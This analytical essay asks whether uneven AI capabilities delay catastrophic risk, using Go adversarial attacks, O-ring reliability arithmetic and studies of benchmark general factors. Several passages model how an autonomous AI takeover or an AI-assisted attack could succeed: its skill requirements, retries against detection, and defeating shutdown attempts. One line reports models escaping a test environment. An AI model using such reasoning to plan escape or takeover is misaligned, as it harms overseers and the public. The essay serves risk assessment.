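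These are judgements, and a specific route to catastrophe could overturn any of them. Planning comes closest to being necessary for an autonomous takeover, because an AI that borrows a plan still has to notice when the plan has stopped working. Extra computing may not make up for an inability to do this. Huang and colleagues gave their models files for recording dead ends and places already searched, and seven of the eight models that could use the files did no better overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When people misuse an AI, they can do the planning themselves.

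None of hacking, persuasion and resource acquisition is a gating capability on its own, but an AI probably needs at least one of them. If it can't break in, talk its way in or pay, it has only the access that people have already given it. The three therefore belong together under an OR gate. In the earlier four-skill example, planning arrived in year 2 and the other three skills in years 3, 5 and 12. If planning plus any one of the others is enough, the danger begins in year 3, nine years earlier than under the gating argument, which requires all four.

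### What chess and Go show about weaknesses

Chess computers beat the best humans while still playing some kinds of position badly. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the machine still made recognisably computer-like errors. Even in its best win, it allowed a forced draw slightly beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

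But speed alone had not been enough. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the project as a student, writes in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that an earlier machine, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in long matches, where opponents had time to learn its mistakes. Hsu concluded that a machine needed to have very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit. Kasparov had shown why in 1996, when he lost the first game to Deep Blue, studied its play, and then won three and drew two of the remaining five. For the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed and also hired a grandmaster to work on its chess knowledge. Search made up for the weaknesses that remained after people had fixed the worst ones.

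Modern engines also have gaps. *Diversifying AI* (2023) examines variations on a puzzle in which Black has far more pieces but neither side can make progress. A version based on stalemate seemed easier for the engine Stockfish than the original, which depends on recognising a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. A weakness like this does an engine little harm unless an opponent can steer the game towards it.

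Opponents did this in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. More search did not remove the weakness, since the attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

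*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Training on examples of the trap stopped the original attacker completely, but after retraining with 8 percent as much computing power as the defence used, the attacker won 92 percent of games. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that still lost 42 percent of games to the final attacker, even with deep search. The third defence, a different type of neural network, was vulnerable to the same trap. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests that the program is vulnerable because rings of this kind are rare when it plays against itself, so it gets too little practice with them.

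The trap also worked against five other strong programs listed in *Adversarial policies in Go*, including Leela Zero and FineArt. That weakens the first test of necessity. If an AI borrows a skill from another model, that model may have the same blind spot, particularly if developers trained both in similar ways.

Go is a better guide when defenders can study a system and choose where to confront it. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and play against it as often as they wanted, and KataGo had no way to avoid a game. An AI planning a takeover might avoid situations it handles badly, and its opponents might get only one attempt to find the flaw. A developer with a copy of the model is in a much stronger position than a government that first encounters it during an attack, though even the developer would have to know which weakness to look for.

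### Luuk's competence circuit

Luuk proposes a formula that mixes compensatory and non-compensatory requirements, called the competence circuit:

competence = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is knowledge relevant to the task, and C is control, the actions a system can take with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each runs from 0 to 1. The IKC term covers what a system achieves by discovering things, and the KC term covers what it achieves by following known procedures. The C term covers what it achieves through power alone, like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state. The three terms can replace one another, although the factors multiplied within a term can't.

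The formula can be rewritten as C(1 + K + IK), so competence is zero without control. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 while knowledge and control stay fixed increases competence by at most half, from 2C to 3C when K = 1. Control therefore matters more than intelligence by construction. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, so it can't serve as evidence for the ranking.

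The formula describes a single moment, whereas an intelligent system could gain knowledge and control over time. Luuk handles this with the chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe described earlier, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks. The conditions are numbered T1 to T6, and the chain branches at knowledge: the system either has the critical knowledge from the start (T2a), or lacks it (T2b) and has to acquire it quickly (T3a). With superintelligence as T1, quick conversion of knowledge into control as T4a, competence as T5 and quick misuse as T6a, the fast route is:

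T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

Existing knowledge can replace discovery here, but nothing can replace control.

Luuk then simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, it picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 5 percent, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.5 percent of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 14.5 percent of the time, so the smarter agent is about six times as fast. As r approaches zero, its advantage approaches a factor of nine, the ratio of their β values.

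| Setting | Time for β = 0.1 | Time for β = 0.9 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Each test took 100 units of time in the physical settings and one in the digital settings, so even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units in the physical world. Adding authorisation delays hurt the smarter agent more because it had wasted little time before they were added. It still finished the digital task in about a third of the ordinary agent's time.

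The ninefold limit depends on setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1, and no measurement of human researchers supports that figure. Compared with an agent with β = 0.009, the limit is 100, and the simulated speedup in the physical setting was 55. The simulated agents also cannot get around an authorisation delay, but real systems sometimes do, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment.

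### Fixed test times and the digital exception

Luuk describes the fixed time per experiment as the model's "strongest structural commitment". A very capable system might design an experiment that tests several hypotheses at once, find a proxy that is easier to measure, or build a better instrument. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, but a system does that testing once and benefits every time it uses the method. Suppose a project needs 100 tests, and developing an instrument that makes each test ten times faster takes as long as ten of the old tests. The whole project then takes as long as 20 old tests instead of 100. Luuk accepts that the simulation leaves this possibility out.

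Running experiments in parallel would also save time. If a discovery needs ten experiments but only three have to follow one another, a system with enough laboratories could finish in the time of three. Luuk answers that many important experiments are slow however many run at once, and that large-scale experimentation itself requires control. Both points are reasonable, but the minimum time would then depend on the longest sequence of experiments that must follow one another, which could be much shorter than the total number suggests. And a minimum of a year or two would rule out only a fast catastrophe.

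The bottleneck is weakest in purely digital domains, where tests can take seconds. Luuk accepts this exception, but it could cover a lot of harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. A system superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In what economists call O-ring production, every link must hold for the whole to work, so an attacker needs to break only one.

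AI research is the most important test of the exception, since a system that could improve itself quickly might acquire its missing skills. This research happens on computers, but large training runs are slow and expensive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used CES to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. A version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes labour and computing power almost perfect complements. In that version, adding AI researchers without more computing power would not produce explosive progress unless new ideas became easier to find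 as research advanced.

The data can't decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names data and the computing power needed to train and run models as other inputs that could run short. Even a well-measured elasticity might not hold in an extreme case. *Comment on Barnett 2025* raises this objection to forecasts of a thousandfold increase in remote labour, because inputs that replaced each other easily in small amounts could stop doing so. Suddenly adding millions of AI researchers would be a change of that size, and companies' past spending doesn't show what its effects would be.

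## Calculating success when every step has to work

A plan's chance of success is the chance that all of its irreplaceable steps work. Economists' standard model for this is the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at the launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) opens with this accident and models any product that a single badly done task can ruin.

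### Kremer's formula

Suppose a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. Kremer defines a worker's quality, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 percent, or someone who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Expected output is:

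E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, such as machinery, α determines how much extra capital helps, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. For a plan that either works or fails, only the part in brackets matters, and each q is the probability that one step succeeds.

Because the qualities multiply, problems in a few tasks can greatly reduce output. If quality halves in both machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 percent, however good the other workers are. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent. He also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. This second assumption rules out running many copies of an AI to make up for a weak skill, one of the substitutes discussed in the previous section.

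The table applies the formula to a ten-step plan.

| Reliability of the steps | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.1 percent |
| All ten at 0.8 | 11 percent |
| All ten at 0.9 | 35 percent |
| All ten at 0.95 | 60 percent |
| All ten at 0.99 | 90 percent |
| Nine at 0.99 and one at 0.3 | 27 percent |

A ten-step plan's chance of success rises steeply only once every step is fairly reliable, because improving one step helps little when the others are likely to fail. If all ten are at 0.5, making one of them perfect only raises the plan's chances from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If nine are at 0.99, improving the last from 0.3 to 0.99 raises the plan's chances from 27 to 90 percent. When all the steps improve together, each extra percentage point of reliability per step adds roughly 10q⁹ percentage points to the plan's chances, where q is the chance that each step succeeds.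 That is about 0.02 points at q = 0.5 and 3.9 at q = 0.9. An AI could improve for years without making a long plan feasible, and then make it feasible with a fairly small further gain.

The last row counts against the gating argument. One skill is far weaker than the others, but the plan still works more than a quarter of the time, and few people would call a catastrophe with those odds out of reach. The weak skill offers much protection only if it is close to useless. If its chance of success were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the plan would work about 0.9 percent of the time.

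In the row for 0.8, by contrast, the plan fails nine times out of ten even though no capability is missing, so a forecaster looking for a single missing capability won't find one. The plan fails because it needs ten moderately unreliable skills to all work. If those skills depend on the same underlying progress, they may all become reliable at about the same time.

In Kremer's model, firms also choose how complicated a product to make, and firms with error-prone workers choose simpler ones. An attacker with an unreliable AI has a similar incentive to look for a shorter plan. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, a three-step plan works 51 percent of the time.

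### Retries, detection and shared causes

The basic formula describes a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^m. A plan with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Repeating a single step can be even more effective than repeating the whole plan. In the example with one step at 0.3, three independent tries at that step would raise its reliability to 66 percent and the plan's chance of success from 27 to 60 percent. This works only if the attacker can tell that the step failed and the failure hasn't spoiled anything else. In one version of Kremer's model, workers check for mistakes between stages, as Rembrandt did when he painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest of the figure was acceptable.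 The best workers then do the final stages, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. By the same reasoning, an attacker would want an unreliable AI to work on the early stages, where a failure wastes the least.

Unlike most factories, attackers have opponents. Suppose an attacker plans up to 20 attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and every failure risks alerting the defenders, who would then end the campaign.

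| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 64 percent |
| 5 percent | 45 percent |
| 20 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 5 percent |

Detection can therefore remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts, even if defenders catch only one failure in five. A program that guesses passwords on the attacker's own computer is near the top of this table, while an open attempt to seize a government is near the bottom.

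Shared causes of failure work like the correlated skills discussed earlier. They help the attacker within a single attempt, where every step has to work, but hurt across repeated attempts, where one success is enough. Ten steps at 0.9 that always succeed or fail together give the plan a 90 percent chance, compared with 35 percent if they are independent. For repeated attempts, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the plan is sound. If it is, each attempt works half the time, and if it isn't, no attempt works. A single attempt then has a 5 percent chance, but 20 attempts have only about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, because most of the uncertainty is about the plan itself. Copies of the same AI are likely to share blind spots, as the Go programs did, so a thousand copies may be worth far fewer than a thousand independent tries.

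### What people do with the time AI saves

In Kremer's basic model, each worker does one task. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the exposure of its tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, these measures overstate how much work people will lose.

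They are about ordinary work, but a small group planning an attack also has limited time. Suppose the group has 20 weeks for ten tasks, and each week spent on a task halves the chance that it fails. If the group spends two weeks on each task, each has a 75 percent chance of success, and the whole plan has about a 6 percent chance. Now suppose an AI takes over five of the tasks and does them as well as the group would have, with the same 75 percent chance of success on each. The group can then spend four weeks on each remaining task, which raises the chance of success to 94 percent for each of those five and to 17 percent for the whole plan.

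The risk has tripled, although the AI is no better than the group at anything. An evaluator who compared the AI with the group task by task would find no uplift (the improvement in what people can do when they have access to AI). To find it, the evaluator has to compare how well people complete the whole plan with and without AI. The example assumes that lack of time was the problem, which may be wrong for hands-on skills. A novice given two extra weeks in a laboratory might still fail, and trials with real novices can test this.

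Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms can automate several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different argument. In one of its examples, an AI finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, and a data scientist checks only the report. Adding another step to the AI's chain requires no extra checking, but it makes the final result less likely to be right. Small improvements in AI may therefore change very little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then a firm reorganises the work all at once.

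A ten-step chain with a 0.8 chance of success at each step needs about nine runs, on average, to produce one good result, while a chain at 0.95 needs fewer than two. If an expert needs a day to check each result, the higher reliability cuts the average checking time from about nine days to less than two. Demirer and colleagues also compared the order of tasks in various occupations with data on AI use, and found that the tasks AI does tend to be next to each other. When the tasks suited to AI were scattered through a job, AI did fewer of them. An assessor should therefore note where the AI's strong steps fall in a route, as well as how many there are. An attacker, though, may be unable to check only the end of the chain, because there is no safe way to inspect the result of a catastrophe and start again.

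### The last weak links in an economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. In a podcast interview introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones describes a chain with 20 links. If machines make 17 of them infinitely strong, the other three still limit how much weight the chain can hold.

Under the CES formula from the previous section, if inputs that make up a share s of the economy become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)). The blog Bayesian Investor gives the model's elasticity, σ, as 0.2, which makes the exponent −0.25. Unlimited supplies of half the inputs would then raise output by 19 percent. Unlimited supplies of 95 percent would roughly double it, and 99 percent would roughly triple it. Output would become unlimited only if all the inputs did. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at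 least* (2026) reports the same 19 percent gain from an illustrative calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour.

Jones and Tonetti support the model with US data. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, because better machines for tasks already automated would have added little. They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti got one of the model's inputs, a list of which tasks businesses automated in which year, by asking ChatGPT.

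Critics object that general-purpose AI would remove the bottlenecks much sooner. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario he found in the paper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, even though companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself.

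These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they don't show that bottlenecks will disappear. Bayesian Investor himself expects new ones, such as energy. The more important problem for the gating argument is that an economy and an attacker need different things. Jones expects some tasks to resist automation for decades, including running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A country has to do both, but an AI taking over a country might not have to. Slow economic growth is therefore poor evidence that a takeover is far off. It is better evidence about whether AI could keep running without human support, which is one of the requirements on Vermeer's list, because power stations, chip factories and repair crews face many of the same bottlenecks as the rest of the economy.

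### Breaking a link

The need to strengthen nearly every link delays the benefits of AI, but Jones points out that an attacker needs to damage only one. In the ten-step table, a saboteur who lowers one step's reliability from 0.99 to 0.3 cuts the system's reliability from 90 to 27 percent. Jones said in the interview that AI able to do everything the best software engineers do on a computer was either here already or less than five years away. He therefore worries about attacks on the electric grid and the financial system, which could come long before AI can run an economy.

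Game theory and simple arithmetic both give this some support. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a contest in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has the advantage on each one, and sometimes its best choice is to surrender without a fight. The arithmetic is similar for a chain of independent links. If 100 links each have a 99 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one breaks is 63 percent.

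But breaking one link usually takes several steps. An attacker might have to get into a bank's network, stay hidden, and find a way to do damage that the bank can't quickly reverse. If there are m targets, and breaking each one takes n steps that each work with probability q, the chance of breaking at least one target is 1 − (1 − qⁿ)^m. With five steps at 0.5, the chance of breaking a given target is 3 percent, and the chance of breaking at least one of ten is 27 percent. At 0.8 per step, the figures are 33 and 98 percent. A missing skill still protects the whole set if every attack needs it, but it protects very little if even a few targets can be broken without it.

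A broken link also doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. One of Jones's own examples is the manufacturer Foxconn's trouble making the iPhone 15, which cost Apple a lot of profit but did not destroy the company. To cause lasting harm, an attacker has to do damage faster than people can repair it or work around it, and that may require the persistence and planning that the AI lacks.

### Weakest-link and best-shot problems

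In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished weakest-link problems, in which the smallest contribution determines the result, from best-shot problems, in which the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this distinction to computer security and illustrated it with a city's defences. If one wall surrounds the city, its lowest point matters, but if the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest wall matters.

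Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, the person with the least to gain relative to the effort required determines the system's reliability, and that reliability falls as more people join if the effort required differs among them. If a single careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe, adding developers would make the world less safe, even if most of them were careful. Attackers often face a best-shot problem, in which the outcome depends on the most capable person. If a thousand people try to misuse a model, that person may succeed even if everyone else fails.

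Extinction reverses this, because humanity survives if one sufficiently large community does. Survival is a best-shot problem for the defenders, and the attacker has to succeed everywhere. That is why the few survivors in Vermeer's pathogen example matter so much. How far the production model applies to a disaster therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

| What the attacker needs | What decides the outcome | Protection from a missing skill |
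|---|---|---|
| To complete one long plan, with no second chance | All the steps multiplied together | Strong, if the skill is close to useless |
| To complete the same plan, with cheap and unnoticed retries | The same product, after repetition has made each step more reliable | Weak, unless repeated tries share the same flaw |
| To break any one part of a fragile system | The defenders' weakest part | Weak, unless every possible attack needs the skill |
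| To reach every place where people could survive | The best-protected refuge | Strong, if the skill is needed to reach that refuge |

Attackers can fail even when a system has weak points, because defenders can respond. In Varian's simplest contest, with one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake. If the attacker's relative costs are lower, the defender has to defend as hard as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. AI could reduce costs for both sides by finding software flaws, which the attacker can exploit and the defender can repair.

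An autonomous takeover could combine several rows of the table. Disabling a government's communications might require only one successful break-in, but staying in power would require keeping computers running, controlling or replacing the people who maintain them, and defeating every serious attempt to switch the system off. An AI with one outstanding skill might be able to disable communications years before it could stay in power.

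## Measuring how uneven AI capabilities are

An AI could be outstanding at one skill for years before acquiring the rest only if its capabilities were very uneven and stayed that way as models improved. Some researchers study this by checking whether the models that do well on one test also do well on others, and some compare a model's scores with people's. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same models.

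### Correlation, components and the general factor

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. To calculate it for tests A and B, convert each model's scores into z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. Then multiply each model's two z-scores and average the products:

r = average of (z_A × z_B)

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. At r = 0.7, a model one standard deviation above average on test A will typically be 0.7 standard deviations above average on test B. If the scores follow a bell curve, such a model still has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below average on B. At r = 0.5, the chance is more than one in four.

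Twelve tests have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to take in, but principal component analysis can summarise them. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, called the first component, then a second that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If the first component captures most of the variation and gives every test a positive weight, one number for a model's overall ability predicts most of its scores. Psychologists call this overall ability a general factor, an idea that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain human test results.

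If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For twelve tests at r = 0.7, this gives 73 percent. Four unrelated tests would still give 25 percent, so a share means little without the number of tests. Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate what the tests have in common from random noise and from what is specific to each test. Some studies report its percentages as shares of all the variation and others as shares of only the common part, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

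A model can be much better at one skill than another even when the two are perfectly correlated across models. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 for hacking and 10, 12 and 14 for resource acquisition. The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor explains every difference between the models, but the best of them is still poor at acquiring resources. A general factor is therefore evidence that skills improve together, but it doesn't settle whether they reach their minimum levels together, which is what the gating argument is about.

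### The evidence for a general factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking different mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

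Part of the difference comes from the tests. An AI can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests have less of the random error that weakens correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The range of skills was also narrow, as Ilić and Gignac acknowledge. Three of the tests covered different areas of knowledge but correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. Half the models had fewer than about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards.

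More recent data give a similar picture. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental abilities in people. The models' combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but their score on one part, a set of abstract picture puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With about ten models, the true value of this second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is only weak evidence that some skills fall outside the general factor.

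The same experiments also revealed a weakness that was easy to work around. In one task, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A weakness on a test may therefore reflect the format of the task, and an AI or its user could sometimes overcome it by changing the format.

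Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Sharing a category made surprisingly little difference. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

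Another analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a weaker general factor, with the first component capturing only about half the variation. One likely reason is that its benchmarks were more varied, including games, computer-aided design and operating a desktop computer as well as exam questions. The second component, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at tasks that require a series of actions with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

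An attacker could use one company's model for long practical tasks and another's for mathematics, and the combination would be less uneven than either model alone.

### How much of the correlation comes from time

Later models are better at almost everything, and that alone makes scores on different capabilities correlate. Suppose hacking and persuasion have nothing in common except that both improve over time, and release date accounts for half the variation in each. The correlation between them would be 0.5 across all models but zero among models released in the same month.

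Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect with 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in each benchmark. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the raw scores and 77 percent after he removed the time trend. Every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated after this adjustment, so time explains some, but far from all, of the general factor.

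A larger study reached a similar result with much more uncertainty. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a July 2026 snapshot of 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among these, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variation before Zhu adjusted for release date and 59.6 percent after. The 95 percent interval for this change ran from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are also compatible with no change.

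Zhu also tested how well a model's other scores predicted its results on benchmarks that imitate paid work. A single average explained 77 percent of the variation in those results, and three factors explained 81 percent. The advantage was small and disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, but it suggests that a single average leaves out some real information about a model's capabilities.

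Model size is another possible common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) concluded that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard was probably a stand-in for size, because bigger models do better on most tests. If size explains the general factor, the skills may be quite separate and still rise together whenever developers build a bigger model.

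Increasing a model's size doesn't always improve every skill, though. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a leaderboard of open models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the results best. Once general ability was accounted for, progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse performance on another. Many of the entries were modified copies of a few original models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

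Whether an analyst should remove the time trend depends on the question. To find out whether the model that is best at hacking today is also the best at persuasion, an analyst should remove the trend by comparing models of the same age. The gating argument is about how skills develop over years, so a test of it should keep the trend, which reflects real progress and affects how close together the skills are likely to arrive.

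### Whether newer models are becoming more specialised

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 because developers no longer all train models the same way. Some, for instance, have trained models to reason at length before answering or to use tools. He divided models into four periods and repeated the analysis for each, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

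| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79 percent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92 percent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80 percent |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64 percent |

The last row is the most striking, but it is also the least reliable because it covers only four models on four tests. Random scores for a sample that size would typically give a first component of around 60 percent, so 64 percent is close to what completely unrelated skills would produce, though related skills could also produce it by chance. Krakauer accepts that this period is too small for a statistical test.

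The fall from 92 to 80 percent is slightly better supported, but it could have another explanation. By 2024 the best models were scoring close to 100 percent on some of these tests. When nearly all models score between 90 and 95 percent, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so correlations shrink even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also reports that, after he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining some skills at the expense of others. But subtracting a factor that weights five tests about equally makes the remaining scores roughly cancel out, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative average therefore can't show a trade-off, although the pattern of individual correlations might. After the subtraction, competition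 mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

The general factor shows no sign of having collapsed in Zhu's newer and larger sample, where the first principal component still captured 79 percent of the variation across 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Some specialisation is plausible, but models that scored well on one benchmark still tended to score well on the others.

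### Placing AI and people on the same four axes

A general factor based only on AI models can't show how their skills compare with people's. In summer 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's single index of capability to four axes and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single axis couldn't fit both people and models, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern.

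The four-axis model is a compensatory item response model, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a weight for each axis, and allows for lucky guesses. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Axis | Typical tests | The best AI compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
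| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, hard mathematics | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older general-knowledge and reading tests | Behind people, but no leading recent model has taken the tests |

This is clear evidence that AI capabilities are uneven, at least on the first three axes. However, the models' lead in science comes partly from their breadth of knowledge. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81 percent and human specialists scored 43 percent, because the questions cover more of chemistry than any one chemist knows. A model that can answer them can't necessarily run a laboratory.

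The data behind the model are very sparse. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and nudged the estimates towards each new AI model in a family being better than the last. The second assumption builds in some of the progress that the results show.

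Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave a different answer about people. In those runs, the best AI was still below the average adult on abstract puzzles but much closer to overtaking the top experts on long tasks. Both answers fitted the scores equally well, so the same data support two noticeably different capability profiles.

The calculation for a non-compensatory version never converged. A version halfway between compensatory and non-compensatory worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

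The non-compensatory version failed to produce an estimate, so the data didn't contradict it, and weak skills may still hold AI back. Six scores per test-taker would be very little data to fit it with, and each score averages many questions that may need different skills. Huang and colleagues did fit a non-compensatory model, but they had answers to individual planning puzzles.

### The jaggedness index

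Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a simpler measure that needs only a model's scores and a human baseline. For each task, Morris and colleagues calculate how far the model is from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks. Each z-score is limited to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. A model with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0.

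Their example uses only a mathematics competition marked out of 15 and a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2 percent (22.8) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41 percent, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
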